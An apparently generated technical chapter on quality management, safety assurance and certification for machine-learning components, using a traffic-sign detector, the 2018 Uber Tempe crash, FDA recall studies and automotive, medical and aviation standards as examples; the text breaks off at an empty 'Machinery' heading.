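# Quality Management and Safety Assurance for Machine-Learning Components in Products

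## What quality management, safety assurance and certification each show

A machine-learning component is a trained model, together with the code that prepares its input and processes its output, that performs a function inside a larger product. Systems that read road signs for a car and software that marks suspected tumours on a scan both contain such components. A company that sells such a product has to convince buyers and regulators that the product is fit for sale. It does so through quality management, assurance and certification, all of which long predate the use of machine learning in products. Quality management governs how the company designs, makes, changes and corrects its products. Safety assurance gives justified confidence that a product's risk of harm is acceptable in its intended use, and security assurance gives justified confidence that the product withstands deliberate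 attack. In certification, an outside body examines some of this work and formally attests to the result.

Quality management, safety assurance and certification are easy to confuse. For example, a quality certificate on a supplier's website usually isn't a statement about the product, though it looks like one. The differences matter more for machine learning than for most technologies because of how developers make models.

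### How a maker builds the component

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the design of a detector that finds traffic signs in images from a car's camera. Software first evens out the light levels in the camera's stream of frames and removes noise. The detector then draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a class, such as "stop sign" or "30 mph limit". A database of nearby objects pools these results over many frames and combines them with information from other sensors. A decision component uses the database to control the brakes, accelerator and steering.

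In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule that the program follows. Nobody knows how to write a rule that finds a stop sign in the six million numbers of a high-definition frame when it is raining and a branch hides half the sign, so developers supply examples instead. They assemble a training set of pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), in which each x is an image and each y is the correct answer for it. They assume that some unknown function f links the two, so that y = f(x). A training program then adjusts the model's parameters until the model's own function, h, comes close to f on the examples. Closeness is measured by the loss, a number that is lower when the model's answers are nearer to the correct ones. Developers want the model to generalise, which means that h also works on images outside the training set, but a low loss on the examples does not guarantee this.

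The work begins with collecting data. Teams drive around with cameras, reuse old image collections or generate synthetic scenes, and each source has its own problems. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the images came from Germany but the car was meant for British roads, so the team had to find and remove signs that mean nothing in Britain. It also had too few images of heavy rain, so it added synthetic ones. People then label the images, mostly by hand, drawing a box around each sign and naming it. They make mistakes, and they need rules for awkward cases, such as whether the box around a half-hidden sign should include the hidden half.

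The team keeps three sets of data apart. Developers train and tune the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. They don't get access to the verification data until they think a model is ready for release, because a model does deceptively well on data that was used to develop it. Training is partly random, so every run produces a different model, and several may meet the requirements. One may miss fewer signs while another raises fewer false alarms, so someone has to choose between them. Finally, engineers integrate the chosen model into the car and check that it still meets its requirements with the real camera and computer.

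Machine-learning components can have written requirements. Paterson and colleagues, for example, derive the requirement that their detector must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. But no more detailed document specifies what the detector should do with a faded sign at dusk. That information is in the images, if it is recorded anywhere. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* describes this as replacing detailed software specifications with representative data sets. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls the resulting difficulty a "specification bottleneck", because formal verification needs stated properties and safety requirements for systems that learn rarely arrive as a complete formal specification.

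This makes omissions harder to notice in a dataset than in an ordinary specification. A reviewer can notice that a specification doesn't mention darkness, but nothing in a folder of 200,000 daylight images shows that night images are missing. Someone has to think of night and then count the images taken at night.

### Control, confidence and acceptance

A quality management system (QMS) is the documented set of responsibilities, processes and records that an organisation uses to control how it designs, makes, changes and corrects its products. The best-known QMS standard is ISO 9001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). More than a million organisations use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, a notice about the new edition from the American standards body ANSI. The new edition keeps the core framework of the previous one.

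ISO 9001 is based on a four-step cycle, which ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the new edition, summarises. An organisation sets objectives, finds the resources and deals with the risks (plan), carries out the plan (do), measures its processes and products against the objectives (check), and improves what fell short (act). For the sign detector, a team might plan for at most one wrong label in a hundred, label the images, have a second person re-check a random sample, and rewrite the labelling instructions if the sample shows three wrong in a hundred. The cycle improves whatever the plan measures, so if the plan never mentions lighting, the team can repeat the cycle for years and still have only daytime images, however well labelled.

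The same draft contains ISO's definition of a "special process" as one whose output nobody can readily or economically validate, which fits machine learning surprisingly well. Welding is the textbook case, because the surest test of a weld is to break it. Factories therefore control the process closely, using qualified welders and recording temperatures. Close control of data and training makes sense for much the same reason, since nobody can try a detector on every scene it will meet. The comparison is limited, however, because no theory connects a tidy training record to the detector's behavior at night in the way that long experience in metallurgy connects a weld's temperature record to its strength.

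Assurance is therefore needed, because it addresses the product itself. It usually takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a product holds in a stated context. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) gives a definition that also covers security, so the argument for the sign detector might have one branch about fog and another about someone putting tape on a sign. Paterson and colleagues insist that a safety claim can only be made for a particular system, role and environment, and that the argument no longer holds outside that context. The same detector, with the same parameters, might be acceptable in a shuttle that crosses a car park at walking pace in daylight but unacceptable on a country road after dark.

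Certification shows whether an outside body accepts the evidence, so it matters which evidence that body examined. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented check of evidence against set requirements. ISO/CASCO's *Competency or management system based standards* (2021), a guide from ISO's committee on conformity assessment, sorts audits by who carries them out. The detector's supplier can audit itself and declare its own conformity. The car maker, as customer, can audit the supplier. An independent certification body can also audit the supplier, and this kind of audit may lead to a certificate. An accreditation body can in turn assess whether the certification body is competent.

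A certification body that audits against ISO 9001 certifies the management system, not the organisation as a whole or its products. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, makes the same point and adds that a certificate does not necessarily ensure that every product conforms.

According to the same statement, a certified organisation is expected to consistently provide products that meet customer and legal requirements. A certificate is therefore some evidence that the maker's products meet their requirements, but it is much less certain that those requirements are the right ones.

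### Two suppliers

Two hypothetical suppliers make sign detectors. The first has an approved plan for collecting images, trained labellers, a signed review at every stage and a record for each image, but all its images come from drives between nine and five in summer. The second is a small, talented team whose detector works well by day and by night. It trained the model on images from a shared drive that people kept overwriting, and it can no longer tell which images it used.

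The careful supplier tests its detector against the 95% requirement, using verification data that its developers have never seen. The detector finds the stop sign in 99% of frames and passes. But the verification images came from the same summer drives. Suppose that the detector finds the sign in only half of dark frames, and that a quarter of the frames in real use are dark. The true rate is then 0.75 × 99% + 0.25 × 50%, or about 87%, which is below the requirement. Even if 5% of the test frames had been dark, the detector would still have scored 96.6% and passed. To avoid this problem, *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a component's failures separately for each situation, such as each kind of weather or lighting, and then weighting them by how often each situation occurs.

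The supplier's test was verification, which checks whether a component meets its written requirements. It did not include validation, which checks whether the product, with the component in it, meets the needs of its intended use. People who buy cars drive them at night, so validation has to include night driving.

The word "validation" causes confusion between professions. Machine-learning developers commonly use it for a step in tuning the model, so a "validation score" in their reports may come from images that helped to choose the model. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks makers to avoid that usage when they apply to sell a device. For the FDA, validation means objective evidence that a device can consistently fulfil the requirements of its specific intended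 use. This definition comes from an older version of the US quality rule. Since 2 February 2026 that rule has taken its vocabulary from ISO standards, as FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* explains. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming year.

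A safety engineer would probably have caught the missing night scenes, because safety work starts from what could go wrong on the road. A hazard is a state of the product that can lead to harm, in this case a car approaching a junction at speed with no stop sign in its object database. One missed frame does not create this hazard, since the camera supplies many frames of the same sign and the decision component needs only enough of them in time. Missing the sign in half the frames, all the way to the junction, may well create it. The engineer then asks under which conditions the detector could cause the hazard, and lighting is an obvious candidate. Paterson and colleagues list normal, bright and dark surroundings among the conditions that their detector's data must cover.

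A quality manager could reasonably object that procedures that overlook night driving were never flawless. ISO defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", and a nonconformity as a failure to meet one. A car's detector is generally expected to work in the dark, so on that reading the careful supplier's detector had a nonconformity from its first day on sale, although none was recorded, and the supplier's process for working out requirements had missed it. An auditor could in principle have noticed, but an auditor can confirm that the supplier has such a process and follows it without knowing enough about cameras to ask about dusk. The more strictly "flawless" is defined, the more the QMS depends on engineering knowledge from outside it.

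The talented supplier's detector is good by assumption, but the supplier is poorly placed to know that. If it can't say which images trained the model, it can't show that the test images weren't among them, and the excellent scores may be partly due to the model having memorised the test images. The supplier could fix this by testing the finished model on newly photographed scenes, which it cannot have seen. Good results would be sound evidence about the detector as it stands, but they wouldn't help the supplier work out whether the model learned from a batch of speed-limit signs that a labelling contractor later admits was wrong.

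If a certification body audited both suppliers against ISO 9001, the careful one could well get its certificate, while the talented one would face a list of nonconformities. A car maker that chose between them on this basis alone would buy the detector that doesn't work at night. An outside assessor who examined each product and its assurance case should reject both for now, the first because its evidence doesn't cover a condition of use and the second because nobody can trace where its evidence came from.

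The careful supplier's records become useful when drivers report missed signs. The supplier logs a nonconformity, adds night images and retrains the detector. This fixes the detector, but corrective action also requires removing the cause of the nonconformity and checking that the removal worked. ISO (2019) points out that a cause and its effect may be in different processes. Here, the fault appears on the road, but its cause is in the collection plan, which someone had copied from a daytime test-track project. The supplier changes its template so that every plan must cover each condition in the operating domain (the conditions in which the product is designed to work) and report test results for each one separately. Some months later, it checks that the plan for its next product, a pedestrian detector, includes people in the dark. With a record for every image, finding the cause might take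 an afternoon. The talented supplier, without such records, could retrain its detector but would have more trouble finding the cause.

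## Listing the ways a machine-learning component can fail

The careful supplier's detector didn't work at night because nobody had listed darkness among the conditions that could make it fail. Requirements, tests and safety arguments all depend on such a list.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is a useful starting point for cars. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in a car's AI parts. These categories describe what is wrong with the component but help less in deciding who should look for the problem. Five more classes help with that: data and label defects, dataset shift, misuse and over-reliance, deliberate attack, and faults introduced by updates. They overlap with ISO's categories, but this does little harm because the list is meant for finding failures. A batch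 of wrongly labelled images, for example, is a systematic error in the data that later appears as an output insufficiency on the road.

The team can fill in the list by drawing a simple grid of the eight classes against the parts of the sign-reading function. The parts are the camera with its clean-up software, the detector, the object database, the decision component and the driver. For each part, the team asks how each class could lead to the hazard, a car approaching a junction at speed with no stop sign in its database. Many of the forty questions will have uninteresting answers, but asking how an update could affect the database might reveal that a new detector numbers its sign classes differently, causing the database to record every stop sign as a speed limit.

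### Eight routes to a missed stop sign

In an output insufficiency, the model gives a wrong answer even though nothing is broken. For example, a branch covers half of a stop sign and the detector draws no box. No error message appears, and there is no faulty line of code to fix. Such misses tend to cluster in particular conditions, which limits how much the car gains from looking at many frames. If the detector missed 5% of frames purely at random, it would miss a sign in ten consecutive frames about once in ten trillion attempts. But a branch that covers the sign in one frame usually covers it in the next one too. Safety analysis should work out which of these misses are dangerous and how the rest of the car can tolerate them.

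Systematic errors come from mistakes in specification, design or production, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. For example, if the clean-up software expects colour values in the order red, green, blue, and a new camera delivers blue first, the detector will receive red signs as blue in every car with that camera. Because such errors are repeatable, the design reviews and ordinary software tests in the quality process should catch most of them. Mistakes in the specification are harder to catch, since testers usually derive their tests from the same specification. Finding them requires a safety analysis that starts from conditions on the road rather than from the specification.

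A random hardware error affects one unit at an unpredictable moment, such as when a stray particle flips a bit in the memory that holds the model's parameters. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a parameter of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which may ruin every output until the computer reloads the model. If one car misreads a road sign that identical cars on the same road read correctly, that points to a random hardware error. Safety analysis covers these errors too, using the chips' failure rates and adding safeguards such as error-correcting memory.

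Data and label defects cause failures because a model learns wrong labels as readily as right ones. If a labelling contractor skipped signs that are more than half hidden, the detector would learn to skip them too. Testing may not reveal this if the same contractor also labelled the test images. Random errors in 2% of the test labels would lower a perfect detector's score to 98%, and somebody may investigate, but a detector that has learned the contractor's mistake can score 100% on test labels containing the same mistake. The quality process's re-checks of sampled labels should catch the mistake, provided that the second person labels from scratch and doesn't work for the same contractor.

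Dataset shift is a difference between the data that a model was built and tested on and the data it meets in use. The night-blind detector had this problem from its first day on sale. The shift can also start later, for example when a road authority replaces painted signs with LED panels that flicker on camera. Missed detections then rise in one region, or from one date onwards, even though the software hasn't changed. Safety analysis can identify conditions likely to change, but no test before release can include a sign that doesn't exist yet, so the quality process also has to monitor the product's performance in the field.

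Some failures come from how people use a component that works as specified. A driver may stop reading speed limit signs because the display has been right for months. Improving the detector can make this worse, because drivers who see an error once a year are probably less likely to keep checking than drivers who see one every day. Safety analysis should treat the user as a part of the system that can fail, rather than attribute an accident to human error and leave the product unchanged. Validation should include trials with ordinary users.

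Deliberate attack differs from the other classes because someone chooses the input. An attacker might stick a pattern on a sign or slip altered images into the training data. If only one ordinary image in a billion would trigger a weakness in the detector, a safety engineer could reasonably neglect it, but an attacker who discovers it can trigger it every time. There may be no sign of the weakness until someone exploits it, so security analysts should look for it by considering what attackers want and what they can reach.

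Finally, an update can make a detector better on average but worse on the signs that matter most. Suppose the old version misses 400 of 10,000 test signs and the new one misses 300. If the old version found 120 of those 300, the update has fixed 220 failures and introduced 120 new ones. If most of the new failures involve stop signs, the car may well be less safe than before. Drivers typically notice soon after the release and complain about things that used to work. Change control, which is part of the quality process, should catch these new failures by comparing the two versions sign by sign.

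### The Tempe crash

Real accidents usually involve more than one class of failure. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, was driving itself at about 44 mph. One operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

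The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Using data from the lidar, a laser distance sensor, it then switched her class several times between "other" and "vehicle" before changing it to "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so the misclassifications were output insufficiencies. The logs don't include their deeper cause. The errors could have come from a data defect, such as too few training examples of people walking bicycles at night, or from a model that couldn't distinguish such shapes at that distance.

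The unstable classes were so harmful because the software was designed to discard an object's previous positions and treat it as new whenever its class changed. Without that history, the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the class then held for a moment, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Neither prediction had the object crossing the car's path. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of objects that were standing still or moving with the traffic. This was a systematic error, since the code worked as its designers intended and would have done the same again in the same conditions.

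The designers had also made little allowance for pedestrians away from crossings. The software didn't give such people the goal of crossing the road. To predict that they would cross, it had to keep classifying them as pedestrians and measure their movement. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they met them routinely, but this knowledge hadn't reached the specification. One could call the result a functional insufficiency, because the system couldn't do something it needed to do, or a systematic error, because someone had left out a requirement. The second label is more useful here because it points to the remedy. A safety analysis that included even one operator would probably have found the gap.

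The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then it delayed braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over, but it didn't alert her when that second began. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

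A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that without the delay, braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up was a large part of the problem. With the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives a little over 20 mph. The delay and the limits were systematic errors in the specification, although the designers had chosen the delay deliberately to protect against false alarms. In trying to contain one output insufficiency, they made another more dangerous. Safety analysts should have caught this by asking what would happen if the operator wasn't looking.

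Earlier changes had removed two other safeguards. Volvo's emergency braking was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Both decisions belong in the same class as faulty updates, even though neither altered a model, and change-control reviewers should have asked what would replace each safeguard.

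The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up again about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. This was both misuse, since Uber banned phones, and over-reliance. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Uber's video checks had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but supervisors still rarely reviewed the recordings.

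These failures stemmed from the company's safety management. The group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience in safety management. This counts as a systematic error in the organisation because the same gaps would have allowed other failures too. It is also why so few of the items listed above had anyone responsible for them.

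The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. But Uber's design relied on one person as the last safeguard against every other failure, a job that the NTSB says humans do very poorly. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the tracking history, allow for jaywalkers and brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation, the software from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber had made several changes at once, the simulation doesn't show which of them would have saved her.

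### What recall records add

A single crash shows how failures combine, but not how common each class of failure is. Medical devices provide a larger sample, because the FDA publishes both its recall records and a list of devices that use AI. Most of these devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker doesn't have to test it prospectively on people.

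*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. Makers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Seventy-nine of the events (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. That share probably overstates how early the problems come, because recently cleared devices haven't had time for late recalls. The paper's survival estimate allows for this and still indicates that the first year is the riskiest, with about 3.4% of devices first recalled in that year and another 3.1% over the next two years combined.

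The same study found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Tinglong Dai, a co-author, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that missing validation was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". A cross-sectional study can't establish that, because makers that skip clinical studies may differ from the others in many ways, and the team adjusted for only a few, such as the medical specialty and whether the company was publicly traded. A spokesperson for the US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

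*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the causes of recalls. It covers 878 AI devices with 510(k) clearance and counts the root causes in the FDA's records for 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 68 (42%), and makers were still investigating 37 (23%). Another 11 (7%) involved changes, for instance to software or to a supplier's product. Software design accounted for 32% of recalls among all software-related devices, so recalls of AI devices look broadly like recalls of other software.

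We can't tell from the 42% how many of those recalls began with a model. The FDA's root-cause categories include mixed-up package labels and incorrect expiry dates, but none covers training data or dataset shift. If a maker discovers that its tumour detector fails on scans from a new brand of scanner, the maker has to choose something like "software design" or "other". The recorded cause also comes mainly from the maker's own investigation, so a maker that never examines its training data won't report it as the cause.

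The most recent of the three studies, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which makers had recalled 43 (4.8%). The team reused the sample from an earlier paper, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, so these figures aren't a new count. They added problem reports from an FDA database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and estimated which features were associated with earlier recall.

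Ren and colleagues report that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a higher hazard of recall than devices with a study. The hazard ratio, which compares recall rates at any given time, was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 16% lower recall rate to one about three and a half times as high, including no difference. The team described a risk as increased when its model gave at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, but a 95% interval lies entirely above 1 only if that probability is at least 97.5%. In the raw counts, makers had recalled 7.2% of the devices with missing information and 2.6% of those with a study. That difference is worth investigating with more data, but this study doesn't settle whether missing information is linked to a higher recall rate.

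The link between hardware and recalls is firmer. Makers had recalled 29 of 239 devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 14 of 664 that were software alone (estimated hazard ratio 4.45, interval 1.92 to 10.66). Many recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have more to do with the equipment than with the model.

The three studies also count different things. Lee and colleagues count each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one software fault can count as five events if the maker sells that software in five cleared products. Chen and colleagues count recalls by root cause, and Ren and colleagues count devices. The difference matters most for misuse. Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, but Chen and colleagues found only two recalls that the records attributed to use error. Both findings can be right, because a report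 that people used a device wrongly doesn't mean that the maker recalled it for that reason. None of the studies measures how often devices fail. Lee and colleagues note that they excluded software updates that makers hadn't labelled as recalls, so their data would miss a faulty model that its maker retrained without labelling the update a recall.

The table below lists failures by cause, and teams can use it to fill in the grid for each part of their product. A list built from recall categories would leave out failures caused by training data and dataset shift, which are among those most specific to machine learning.

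| Failure class | Mechanism | Example | How it shows | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | The model's answer is wrong although nothing is broken | The detector misses a half-hidden sign; Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Errors without an error message, often clustered in certain conditions | Safety analysis |
| Systematic error | A mistake in specification, design or production | Swapped colour values; Uber's discarded tracking history and braking delay | The same failure whenever the same conditions recur | Quality process for design and code; safety analysis for the specification |
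| Random hardware error | A chip or sensor fails unpredictably | A flipped bit changes a model parameter | One unit fails while identical units work | Safety analysis |
| Data and label defects | The model learns from wrong or missing examples | A contractor skips half-hidden signs | Good test scores but poor results in use; labellers disagree | Quality process |
| Dataset shift | Conditions in use differ from the data | Night driving; new LED signs | More errors in one place or after one date | Safety analysis before release; quality process afterwards |
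| Misuse and over-reliance | People use the product wrongly or stop checking it | A driver stops reading signs; Uber's operator watched television | Nobody steps in when the component fails | Safety analysis, with user trials |
| Deliberate attack | Someone chooses inputs or alters data to cause a failure | A pattern stuck on a stop sign | Possibly nothing until someone exploits it | Security analysis |
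| Faults brought in by updates | A change adds an error or removes a safeguard | A retrained detector misses signs that it used to find; Uber removed the second operator | Problems that begin soon after a change | Quality process, through change control |

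## Finding out which laws and standards apply

The eight failure classes are the same for any product, but the rules for dealing with them are not. They depend on what the product is, where its maker sells it and what the maker intends the component to do. A team can find them by working through four steps in order:

1. State the component's intended purpose.
2. Decide whether the component performs a safety function.
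3. Find the law that governs the product in each market.
4. Find the sector's standards for quality, safety and machine learning, and check the status of each.

The intended purpose covers what the component does, in which product, for whom and under what conditions. Suppose one car maker uses the sign detector to show the speed limit on the dashboard, while another uses it to make the car brake for stop signs. The second maker has many more rules to follow, even if both use the same model.

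A component performs a safety function if its job is to prevent or lessen harm. The team should also ask whether a wrong output could hurt someone, because a component without a safety function can still be dangerous. For the dashboard display, the team may well answer no to both questions, because the driver can still read the signs. The team should record its reasons, because a later change can invalidate them. For example, if the display is later connected to the cruise control, a "30" misread as "80" will make the car speed up.

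Which laws apply depends on the product rather than the machine-learning model in it. In the EU, for example, an authority must approve each type of car before the maker can sell it, whereas car makers in the US certify their own cars against federal standards.

Standards are voluntary by default, but laws, contracts and regulators can give them force. US regulators have written ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, into law. Car makers put IATF 16949, the automotive quality standard, into their supply contracts. Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, as a way to show compliance, and applicants who use another method must convince them that it works. In the EU, following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the product conforms. Certification is separate from legal obligation, so a company can be certified to ISO 9001 even though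 that standard isn't binding. ISO 13485 binds makers who sell devices in the US whether or not they have a certificate.

### Cars, and the gap that ISO 26262 leaves

IATF 16949 adds automotive requirements to ISO 9001, such as analysing how a part can fail and getting the customer's approval before series production. Many car makers won't buy from a supplier that isn't certified to it. The standard has requirements for embedded software but none specific to trained models.

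Most of the binding rules are in UN vehicle regulations, which the EU and many other countries apply when they approve a type of car. The regulations cover functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, as well as cybersecurity and software updates. UN regulators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could control it. Together, these ratings give an integrity level from A to D, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. Higher levels require stricter design and testing. The standard is voluntary, but car makers commonly require it from suppliers, and commercial assessors issue certificates for it.

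ISO 26262 isn't enough for a trained model, mainly because it deals with hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. A sign detector's misses at night, for example, are output insufficiencies, which occur without a malfunction. ISO 26262 does cover specification mistakes, such as omitting the requirement to work at night. But even with that requirement, no training run produces a detector that finds every sign, and the remaining misses can occur even if nobody made a mistake.

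Some of the usual software methods also lose their value. Testers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If a program has a branch for speeds above 130 km/h and no test goes that fast, coverage will be below 100%. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Their paper is about aircraft, but ISO 26262 relies on coverage too.

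ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing malfunctions. The team looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun behind a sign, that expose a weakness in the function. It then improves the function or restricts its use, and tests widely enough to argue that few dangerous conditions remain undiscovered. The standard applies where safety depends on using sensors and algorithms to perceive the surroundings, so it covers the sign detector. ISO gives an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance as an example of what the standard does not cover.

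ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. Much of what it adds concerns how models are developed. For example, it sets out a life cycle for datasets that includes safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. It also covers retraining, data from the field and confidence in training software.

It can't replace the other two standards, because it doesn't cover hazard and risk analysis. It also sets no fixed threshold for passing. ISO explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Each team has to build a safety argument for its own project instead, so two competent teams may settle for different amounts of evidence. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI technology. A decision tree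 with a dozen branches would probably qualify, because a reviewer can read it like ordinary code.

These documents are changing. ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post from a testing company, described plans to tailor the software part to machine learning and gave 2027 as the earliest release date. That date now looks optimistic, because in March 2026 the first part was at ISO's preparatory stage, with several rounds of comments and voting still to come. ISO's *WD 26262-7.2*, the revision of part 7, is a working draft. For now, a team needs the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 together with ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

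UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, including machine learning, but the maker chooses the design and acceptance criteria. Its third edition dates from 2023. The standard would be useful for a driverless shuttle but is barely relevant to a speed-limit display.

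### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines risk more broadly than ISO 26262. It requires makers to identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions. A tumour detector that performs badly on scans from a new brand of scanner is therefore within its scope even if nothing has broken. This is probably one reason the medical device sector has no separate counterpart to ISO 21448. The maker estimates each risk, reduces it and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't set the acceptable level. BS/AAMI 34971 gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, including problems such as biased data and over-reliance.

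ISO 13485 is the quality management standard for medical devices, and outside bodies certify manufacturers against it. The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation makes the 2016 edition binding in the US, with some additions. The FDA doesn't require a certificate and does its own inspections.

IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle. It sorts software into classes A, B and C by how badly a failure could hurt someone, and requires the most detailed design and testing for class C. The standard helps a team show that it controlled its versions and resolved known problems, but does not require the training scans to resemble the patients' scans. IEC published the standard in 2006, amended it in 2015, and has been preparing a second edition.

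### Aircraft

DO-178C requires developers to trace airborne code to written requirements and to provide more evidence for more critical functions. Criticality levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explain that tracing doesn't work for neural networks because nobody can identify a requirement by reading the weights.

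A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing a standard to fill this gap, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. It adds a stage for machine learning between system design and software development. Developers set requirements for the machine-learning component, manage the data, train and verify the model, and then check that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did in the laboratory. DO-178C continues to apply to the software that runs the model. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

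In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the document in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists it as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases should follow by mid-2027.

The FAA is also concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model. It expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA is handling applications case by case while it gains experience. For example, it has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function.

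EASA is writing general rules for AI first, and a second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. The first proposal, dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*), contains specifications for trustworthy AI that, according to EASA, respond to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not responded to them by September. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. None of this is binding yet, but applicants already use the earlier concept papers to agree on special conditions with the agency.

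### Machinery

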